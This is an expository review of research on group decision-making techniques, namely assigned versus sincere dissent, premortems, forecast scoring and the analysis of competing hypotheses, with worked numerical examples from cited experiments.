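Videotapes of the discussions suggest how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed, the members compared preferences and stopped without exchanging any facts. The groups that disagreed also said more about C, which statistically accounted for their better decisions.

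The researchers could choose who sat with whom, but they could not assign opinions at random. Students who picked C from a sheet that made C look mediocre may have been better judges than the other students, which would explain part of the 62%. The comparison between 7% and 26% is less open to this objection because everyone in it had first picked a wrong candidate.

More discussion does not always lead to better decisions, though. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, also gave groups a hidden-profile task and trained some of them to avoid the usual mistakes. Trained groups discussed more of the facts but did not make better decisions. Disagreement did improve decisions in untrained groups. Decision quality was related to how members individually weighed the information, not to what the group discussed. Sharing a fact does little good if people dismiss it because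 it contradicts what they already think.

### Assigned critics against real ones

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement and devil's advocacy in one experiment. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member differed from the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how much each group looked for information that supported the option it already favoured.

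Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search. Summarising their research on such groups, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that contrived dissent reduced the bias, but by less than genuine dissent. Confidence was an important link between disagreement and search in the 2002 experiment, probably because people who find that everyone agrees with them become surer and then see less reason to look at contrary evidence. A drop in confidence may therefore be useful if it comes early enough to change what people read. But the purpose of a balanced search is a correct decision, and the experiment did not test whether the groups reached one.

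Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used the same four combinations to study the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives several times. The tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The two kinds of dissent may work better together than apart, perhaps because an official critic makes it easier for a member with real doubts to speak. Putting in less money is only a proxy for good judgment, because persisting is sometimes right.

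Two hidden-profile experiments on assigned dissent reached different results. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 28 three-student groups each worked through four cases, such as choosing a flat or a job applicant. In half the groups, each member had to argue for each of the three options in turn, for three minutes at a time, whatever they really thought. Before the discussion, all three members usually preferred the same wrong option.

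The groups with assigned advocates mentioned 44% of the private facts, compared with 38% in ordinary discussions, and improved with practice. Yet their decisions were not significantly better. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of the hidden profiles ended in a correct choice, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and groups found the right answer only when at least one member had preferred it at the start. With only 14 groups of each type, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The groups also had just 13 minutes per case, about half the time that disagreeing groups spent on the pilots. Because everyone argued for every option, no member remained a critic for the whole discussion.

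Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found in *Uncovering hidden profiles* that an assigned critic did help. The groups had to solve a murder mystery whose clues were divided among the members. Roberto (2012) explains in *Devil's Advocates* that the researchers told one member of some groups to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. These groups made better decisions than groups without a critic, but also had more personal friction. The researchers did not observe what the critics did, so they cannot say whether the critics attacked a favoured suspect or simply asked what else people knew. They also warn that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, which could explain why the 2006 advocates failed.

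A student thesis supports the same conclusion. Kasi (2018), in *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, put 148 people into groups of four for a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate gave more accurate answers and felt less cohesive, but their reported trust did not differ significantly.

These results do not contradict Nemeth's. Neither Waddell and colleagues nor Kasi compared the assigned critic with a sincere one, and Nemeth did not measure accuracy. An assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than someone who really disagrees. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found this order for one-sided search. The same order for accuracy is a plausible guess, because none of these experiments tested both kinds of critic on a question with a known answer.

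### When no sincere critic is available

Defenders of devil's advocacy can reply that an organisation cannot produce sincere dissenters on demand. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept this. An organisation can build disagreement into a group only if it can choose the members and knows their opinions beforehand. A board of directors may have the same members for years, and they may sincerely agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say researchers need to find substitutes for real dissent in such groups.

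On present evidence, an assigned critic is a reasonable substitute for a sincere one, and Schwenk's pooled results also support using one. But in their 2006 paper on advocacy, Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that everyone in those older experiments had received the same information. The critic may therefore have helped each person use facts they already had, which is easier than drawing out facts that only one person has.

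The reply is weaker when sincere dissenters exist but keep quiet. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that people in organisations often withhold a differing view because they fear others' judgment or feel pressure to conform. A manager who sees no disagreement in a meeting may then appoint a devil's advocate while someone in the room has a real objection. Asking everyone to write down a judgment before the discussion, as the researchers did with the pilots, would show whether the agreement is real. This takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it before appointing a devil's advocate.

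Reviews of a single plan or argument usually meet both conditions for building in disagreement, because the organisation appoints the reviewers for the occasion and can ask them for a provisional opinion first. It therefore has much less excuse to rely on contrived dissent.

### Independence and disagreement

Rules for reviewers tend to require independence. The American bank supervisors' guidance on effective challenge does so, but it doesn't address whether the critics think the model is wrong. Independence makes it safer to voice an objection, but it doesn't ensure that a reviewer has one. An outside consultant with the same training as the authors may be fully independent and share all their assumptions. An engineer on the project may think its central test is worthless but depend on the project's manager for promotion.

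The Catholic Church has used both assigned and sincere critics. According to Nemeth, it created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 and abolished the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens was independent of the Church and believed his criticism, but the Church judged his argument irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his argument still led to better scrutiny of the evidence, but nobody can check this, since a decision about sainthood has no outcome to score.

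Nemeth's second experiment also gives organisations a reason to be careful about how they describe the reviewer's job. The sincere advocate lost her influence once others knew that the experimenter had asked her to play the part, so a reviewer with real objections might also lose influence if given the title of official critic. The pilot-selection experiment offers a better model. Its organisers chose people for their differing opinions, but told them only to find the best candidate. An organisation could likewise ask a reviewer for an honest assessment without telling them to disagree.

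*Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item questionnaire, tested on 1,481 people, that measures how disposed someone is to dissent. It might identify people who will speak up. But a person who enjoys disagreeing with everything may have no particular reason to doubt the conclusion under review, and colleagues may learn to discount their objections.

People who sincerely disagree about catastrophic risk from AI are easy to find, since sceptics and worriers have argued about it for years. The hidden-profile results suggest choosing reviewers from among them partly for what they know. Disagreement helped the students largely because it brought out facts that only one member knew. Reviewers who have all read the same documents have fewer such facts to share, however strongly they disagree.

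## Does imagining failure in advance improve plans and forecasts?

Gary Klein designed the premortem for teams in which somebody already knows what is wrong with a plan but has not said so. Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that this silence is one reason projects fail. Researchers have found in experiments that the exercise lowers people's confidence and can produce a better list of risks. One small field experiment suggests that it also improves performance, but there seems to be no evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate.

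Once the team has heard the plan, the leader starts the exercise by announcing that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded every reason. The project manager then looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

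In one premortem Klein describes, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut and, by Klein's account, the project was highly successful. The quiet member and the developers each held a fact the other needed, much as in a hidden-profile task. But a premortem combines private writing, taking turns and the assumption of failure, and an anecdote can't show which of these brought the facts out. Simply asking everyone to write down their worries might have revealed the same facts.

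### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites only one piece of research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already happened. In *The premortem*, Collins compares the study with Klein's account of it. People in the study who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein, however, writes that prospective hindsight increases the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", which presents an increase in the number of reasons as an increase in accuracy.

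The 1989 result doesn't show whether the extra reasons are real weaknesses. Suppose a team lists ten reasons why a plan could fail, and six of them are real weaknesses. A 30% increase would take the list to 13. The number of real weaknesses found could rise from six to nine if all three extra reasons are real, or stay at six if none are, in which case the useful share of the list would fall from 60% to 46%.

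The claim has since spread to organisations that manage serious hazards. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, cites Klein's article as evidence that assuming failure improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30%. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) also analyses 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. Sessions took about three hours and identified 32 risks on average. Of 425 risks recorded in projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems.

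That share exaggerates the method's advantage. The premortem came first, so every obvious risk counted toward its share, and later reviews could add only what it had missed. The later reviews also found about the same mix of serious and minor risks as the premortem did. EFCOG had no comparison group and did not report which of the 1,232 risks had come true, although some projects must have run long enough for someone to check.

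### Better risks and better performance

A fairer test compares the premortem with another use of the same time. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop compared it with brainstorming and found it superior in three of the tests. Collins describes the experiment, which Gallop and colleagues published in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The teams also recommended changes to the plan.

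A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and the changes for creativity and usefulness, without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 on both scales, and recommended more effective changes. The scenario came from a real project, and the panel found that the premortem teams were also better at foreseeing the risks that project had missed.

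This is the best evidence that a premortem helps people see what is wrong with a plan, because a hit depended on the historical record and not just on the panel's opinion. But 101 people make at most 25 teams of that size, or about a dozen for each technique, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Counting hits also leaves out false alarms, and a team can match more of the real failures just by listing more risks. People brainstorming usually talk from the start, so the premortem's private writing may explain the result as well as imagining failure does.

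Researchers at Michigan Technological University measured performance directly and objectively. In their study, 52 army cadets worked in teams to complete six timed field exercises that required planning. The teams used a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military evaluation of the plan for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on a single approach, without taking longer to plan or act. But teams in a field exercise soon see whether their plan is working, so the result may not carry over to plans whose failure would take years to appear.

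Two more experiments at the same university compared the premortem with asking people to describe a worst-case scenario. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons and solutions, but not significantly different numbers of them. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. So it is uncertain whether assuming failure adds much to imagining a worst case, even when judged by the number of reasons and solutions, which is a weak measure.

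Good objections are useful only if someone acts on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams (68 people) that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a game. Teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

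Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan, or drag out the process in a futile effort to remove all risk, even though a plan with very little risk may also have little to offer. They also fear leaks, so they have held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. This protects people who voice doubts, but without a record nobody can check later which doubts were right.

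### Lower confidence

Other experiments have measured how confident people feel after a premortem. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked each of 178 university students to use one of five methods to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

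Veinott and her colleagues concluded that the premortem was a valuable tool for crisis planning. But nobody carried out the plan, so nobody knows how much confidence it deserved. If the plan was good, the students in the premortem group made the largest mistake, because their confidence fell the most. The later rise in their confidence may mean that their solutions were good, or only that they found it reassuring to have an answer to each objection.

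*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott) reports a similar drop in confidence among 53 students. The plan was a university's email giving people five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. Keysor and colleagues infer that the procedure led to better ideas, but the results they give are ratings of confidence and understanding.

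They also had 43 students do a premortem either alone or in groups, and found no significant difference between the two. If the method works mainly by helping people speak up, groups should benefit more. But students have little reason to keep quiet about a plan for changing passwords, so this was a poor test of Klein's idea.

The largest set of studies is in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022). Its 2,345 participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how well they would do at anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it should be good or bad, or were not asked to imagine one.

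People who had imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with those who had imagined success. They also gave more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to act to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

Gandhi and colleagues regard blaming outside causes as a self-serving bias that the premortem makes worse. That is plausible for a health goal but less clear for basketball, where luck decides many games and someone who blames it for a wrong prediction may well be right. The participants also judged their own prospects, without colleagues who might have voiced private doubts. The studies therefore test the effect of imagining failure on individuals, but not the effect on a team that Klein had in mind.

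Participants in the two sports studies were paid according to the results, so the researchers had the data to score accuracy. But the poster for *Problems with Premortems* gives results only for confidence, reasons and action. No full paper seems to have followed. The work appeared in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022, and Gandhi's CV (2025) lists talks, a poster and prizes for it, but no journal article or working paper.

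### When a drop in confidence helps

Suppose a team gives its plan a 95% chance of success, holds a premortem, and lowers the figure to 70%. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows whether this improved the forecast. If the true chance of success is 90%, the original forecast will score 0.0025 nine times in ten and 0.9025 one time in ten, for an average of 0.0925. The revised forecast will average 0.13, so the premortem has made the forecast worse. If the true chance is 60%, the same revision makes it better.

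| True chance of success | Expected score of a 95% forecast | Expected score of a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0925 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.3625 | 0.25 |

For a forecast *f* and a true chance *p*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term reflects chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. Lowering the forecast from 95% to 70% therefore improves the expected score only if the true chance is below 82.5%, the midpoint. A team that doesn't know whether its plan's true chance is above or below 82.5% cannot tell whether the premortem improved its forecast.

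The Brier score is of little use for judging changes to very small probabilities. If a premortem raised an estimate of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the lower figure was right, the expected score would worsen by only about 0.0001. Yet the new estimate would be a hundred times too high, which could easily change a decision.

Some groups do need to lower their confidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 estimates from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. On those statements, a forecast of 90% scores 0.354 on average (lower is better), while a forecast of 60% would have scored 0.246. Making every estimate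 less certain would have improved the results of 96% of the officials.

The Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious instead, perhaps because managers would review their reports, whereas Friedman measured quick survey answers. A premortem may therefore help more early, when people rely on first impressions, than at the end of a long review that has already made them cautious.

But there are quicker ways to make people cautious. Friedman gave randomly chosen officials a short explanation, which took about two minutes to read, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. These officials then averaged a score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. Even so, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, better than either group's average.

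A premortem should do more than this note did to justify three hours of a team's time. It should lower confidence in weak plans more than in strong ones. The experiments on the lockdown and the passwords could not test this, because everyone in each experiment evaluated the same plan. A better experiment would use past plans, some that worked and some that failed, and test whether a premortem helped people tell them apart.

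### Explaining more than one outcome

Research on explanation gives some reason to suspect that a premortem lowers confidence in good and bad plans alike. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a robust effect called explanation bias, in which people who explain how a hypothetical event might happen then judge it more likely, even though they know it is hypothetical. In a 1977 experiment, people read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They then judged the event they had explained to be more likely.

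A premortem asks people to explain an imagined failure, which should make failure seem more likely whatever the plan's merits. This may cancel out the overconfidence of a team that has spent weeks explaining why the plan will work, but it may make an outside reviewer with no prior view too pessimistic.

Psychologists have tested a related instruction, "consider the opposite." Lord, Lepper and Preston found in 1984 that it reduced bias in how people judged new evidence on a social issue, and that it worked better than telling them to be fair and unbiased. Hirt and Markman list several other experiments in which explaining the opposite outcome reduced bias, but they doubt that the outcome people explain has to be the opposite one.

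In the first experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the material showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why there might be no relationship. Others explained two of these possibilities, or none. All the students then estimated the real correlation, from −1 to 1.

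| What students explained | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk-takers do better | 0.65 |
| Risk-takers do worse | −0.17 |
| No relationship | 0.29 |
| Any two of these | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.32 |

Giving a second explanation removed the effect of the first, whether or not the two were opposites. Students who gave two explanations were as confident in their estimates as the other students, so they had not simply become unsure of everything. When they justified their answers, they were as likely to mention a possibility they had not explained as one they had. Hirt and Markman conclude that working through one alternative prompts people to think of others.

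In a second experiment, 548 students read about two school football teams that were about to play each other. Explaining a convincing win for one team made students favour that team. If they also explained a close win for the same team, their predictions returned to near those of students who had explained nothing, even though the facts they remembered still favoured the team they had written about. In a third experiment, explaining an alternative corrected predictions only when people found it plausible. A far-fetched story about how a plan might fail is therefore unlikely to correct anyone's optimism.

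The researchers measured bias in these experiments by comparing participants' judgments with those of people who had explained nothing, who may also have been wrong. The students who gave two explanations still estimated a correlation of about 0.3 from material that showed no correlation. They may have drawn on sensible beliefs about firefighting, but the researchers had no true figure to compare with the students' estimates.

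The results suggest that in a premortem, the team should explain how the plan might succeed, or partly succeed, as well as how it might fail. Listing pros and cons is a similar exercise. In the lockdown experiment, it lowered confidence only about half as much as the premortem did. This made it appear weaker, but the smaller drop may have reflected better judgment if explaining failure creates its own bias.

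Naming an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110% and exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

Friedman recommends dividing the probability among several possibilities, which is also the idea behind analysis of competing hypotheses. In 2002, American intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and there was already evidence for that explanation. In a premortem, the analysts would have assumed that their conclusion was wrong, but they would still have had to think of the rockets and judge how likely that explanation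 was.

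## Does the analysis of competing hypotheses make analysts more accurate?

Richards Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to prevent errors like the one about Iraq's aluminium tubes. In controlled trials, people who used ACH have generally been no more accurate than people who worked however they liked. There have been few trials, though, and several did not measure accuracy.

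### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out this procedure:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis.
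4. Reword or add hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column, trying to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
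8. Say in advance what future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer thought the third step mattered most. He believed that much of the evidence analysts rely on fits their favourite explanation but also fits the others, just as a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. This is also why he counted only the marks against a hypothesis. It is easy to list many facts consistent with a reasonable hypothesis, but one fact that contradicts it may be enough to reject it.

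Heuer later developed the method with Randolph Pherson, whose company produces training material for analysts. Analysts now usually score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative scores. Suppose one hypothesis scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher, with a total of −1 against −2, although almost none of the evidence supports it.

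Supporters of the procedure argue that few people can keep five hypotheses in mind and remember how each fact bears on all of them, but a matrix can hold all of this. They also say that filling it in makes analysts spend time on explanations they would otherwise have dismissed, and that it leaves a record in which colleagues can find the cell they disagree about. Heuer did not promise correct answers, but he said the procedure improves the odds of getting one.

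Heuer gave the example of India's nuclear tests in 1998, which surprised American intelligence agencies. They had reported no sign that India would test soon. Heuer argued that analysts using ACH would have considered whether India was hiding its preparations and, if so, whether they could expect to see any evidence. That is a good question, but Heuer already knew what India had done when he decided which hypothesis the analysts should have added.

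Mandel and colleagues quote an American government handbook that calls the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence. They also quote a 2017 review of 12 analytic techniques by the intelligence scholar Stephen Coulthart, who judged ACH effective and its evidence base highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject Coulthart's conclusion because most of the earlier studies were small and had not measured accuracy.

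### Four tribes and a tie

For their own trial, Mandel and colleagues wrote a problem whose correct answer can be calculated. A government has captured a randomly chosen man from a fictional region with four tribes. A truth serum makes him answer honestly, and the analyst has to work out which tribe he belongs to. The table gives each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of its members who match the man on each of 12 features.

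| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of population** | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Under 40 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses social media | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Speaks Zebin | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Employed | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Does not practise a religion | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
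| Not of high social status | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| No political affiliation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Not fair-skinned | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| **Total ACH score (illustration)** | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the man belongs to a given tribe is the tribe's share of the population multiplied by its 12 percentages, divided by the total of these products for all four tribes. This treats the features as independent within each tribe, as the researchers did. The man is most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46%.

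The ACH scores in the table are illustrative and don't come from the study, where analysts chose their own ratings. A match of 10% scores −2, a match of 25% scores −1, and anything higher scores 0. All four tribes total −7, so an analyst who followed this rule would have no reason to prefer any of them.

One reason for the tie is that the scores leave out the base rates, which here are the tribes' shares of the population. The matrix doesn't reflect that there are nine times as many Dengo as Acanda. This omission would mislead even an analyst who weighed all 12 features perfectly, because without the base rates, Bayes' rule puts the Acanda first, at 36%, and the Conda second, at 33%.

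The scores also leave out how strongly the evidence supports a tribe. Ten of the features cancel out exactly when one compares the Acanda with the Bango, or the Conda with the Dengo. The other two, clothing and skin colour, together favour the first tribe in each pair by a factor of 2.25. But both score zero for every tribe, because none of their percentages is low enough to count as inconsistent.

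Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If a match of 40% also scored −1, the Dengo would drop to −9 and come last, although they are the second most likely tribe. Mandel and colleagues describe three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence mildly contradict one hypothesis and that three contradict another more strongly. They differ only in how strong a contradiction must be to score −2. The first hypothesis scores −5 for all three analysts, but the second scores −6 for one, −5 for another and −3 for the third. So one analyst prefers the first hypothesis, one ranks them equally, and one prefers the second.

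Adding up negative scores can rank hypotheses correctly if each score is the logarithm of a probability, which is negative for any probability below 100%. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. An analyst could score −2.3 for a match of 10%, −1.4 for 25%, −0.7 for 50% and −0.1 for 90%, then add the logarithm of the tribe's share of the population. The totals would rank the tribes exactly as Bayes' rule does, because strong support would count as a very small penalty. Heuer suggested that analysts could sometimes write a probability in each cell, but his chapter has no rule for combining those probabilities with one another or with a base rate.

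Leaving out the base rate matters most when one hypothesis is a rare disaster. Suppose 1 project in 1,000 ends in disaster, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those projects and 10% of the others. On the illustrative scale, the sign scores −2 for the hypothesis that a project is safe and 0 for disaster, so disaster ranks higher in the matrix. But by Bayes' rule, a project with the sign has about a 0.9% chance of disaster.

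### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues gave the four-tribe problem to 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half the analysts to take their ACH course before the problem and told them to use all eight steps. The other half took the course afterwards and could approach the problem however they liked. Everyone worked alone, gave a probability for each tribe, and rated how useful each feature was.

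The researchers measured error as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and those calculated with Bayes' rule. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 lower with ACH to 0.11 higher. The trial makes a large benefit from ACH on this problem unlikely, but it does not establish that ACH made analysts less accurate.

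Mandel and colleagues also checked how well analysts ranked the hypotheses. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rankings matter because supporters could object that ACH is for ranking hypotheses, not for assigning them exact probabilities.

ACH helped analysts recognise which features were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of how much each feature improves the chance of naming the right tribe, compared with 0.17 for the other group. Yet analysts in the ACH group who rated the features well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly, whereas better ratings went with smaller errors in the other group. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this and want someone to repeat the test. They suspect that working along the rows teaches people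 to judge evidence, but that the scoring rule is a poor way to use what they have learned.

The analysts' written work complicates that explanation. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the notes of the same 50 people. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group added up only the inconsistent evidence, as the course had taught. Another 19 counted evidence on both sides. The trial therefore tested what analysts do after an ACH course, which is useful to an employer paying for one, but it did not isolate the effect of Heuer's rule. Following the rule more faithfully might not have helped, since it can produce a four-way tie on this problem. Twenty of the 25 analysts gave at least two tribes the same rank.

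The clearest sign of harm in the trial is that only 3 analysts in the ACH group used the base rates, compared with 13 in the other group. This seems to have made little difference to the final choice, however. Nine of 25 analysts with ACH picked the Conda, as did 8 of 24 without it, and guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The two groups may also have worked more similarly than the design intended, because 14 of the untrained analysts drew a matrix like Heuer's unprompted.

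Neither group did well. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 0.13, and using each tribe's share of the population as its probability would have produced an error of 0.10. Most of the analysts' error came from giving the four tribes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. When the same analysts were asked whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to roughly 100%.

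### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues corrected the incoherent totals by replacing each analyst's four figures with the closest set that added up to 100%. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. It also removed nearly all the difference between the two groups, so the ACH group's larger error came mainly from its inflated totals.

The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09. Together, correction and averaging cut the error by 61%.

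That figure overstates the benefit of averaging. Mandel and colleagues put random numbers through the same procedure, and averaging reduced their error by about as much. The average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe. A uniform 25% has an error of 0.13, compared with 0.33 for unaveraged random numbers, so averaging can cut the error by about 60% even when the numbers contain no information. Much of the analysts' gain likewise came from cancelling out extreme answers.

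The analysts' answers contained some information. The more of them the researchers averaged, the closer the ranking of the tribes came to the correct order, which did not happen with random numbers. But the final error of 0.09 was only slightly better than the 0.10 anyone could get by copying the population shares. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most people share, and about two-thirds of these analysts had ignored the base rates.

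Most of the reduction in error came from averaging the estimates of just three people. Giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more coherent did not help here, although it had helped in an earlier study of general-knowledge questions. Mandel and colleagues also cite a study of a classified American prediction market where analysts made forecasts and could see the group's combined estimate. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis on the same questions.

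Correcting totals and averaging are attractive when outcomes are unknown because neither requires learning what happened, unlike Mandel and Barnes's correction of the Canadian forecasts. Any organisation can ask three reviewers for separate probabilities, check that each set adds up to 100%, and average them.

Very small probabilities are an exception, because the result depends heavily on the kind of average. If one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1 in 1,000. Without known outcomes, nobody can tell from experience which average is better.

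### Other trials

An early experiment by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, comes closest to showing that ACH improves accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that Folker found a significant advantage over less formal approaches. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the same results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

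Cheikes and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. They emailed 24 employees of a research corporation 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The participants judged three explanations: a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, static electricity had ignited it, or a gun captain had planted a device. Nobody has conclusively established the cause, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. Instead, they measured whether participants who already favoured an explanation gave more weight to later evidence for it.

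On this measure, a correlation of zero would mean no bias. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among people who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result for novices is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it comes from seven people who used the method and five who did not. The researchers also combined nine correlations from those few people as if each came from a different group, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The study was published again in 2008 with a different first author, Paul Lehner, so it is easy to count twice.

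Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe two further trials. In one, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the tendency to overweight evidence because of its position in a sequence. In the other, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin asked people to judge three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Participants' judgments became less coherent after they used it and were not significantly more accurate than a control group's. The average of their judgments also became less accurate.

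The second trial exposed another weakness in the matrix. Participants treated two pieces of evidence that always occurred together as if they were independent, and they did this more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. If five newspapers repeat one anonymous source, an analyst who gives each paper its own row will count that source five times.

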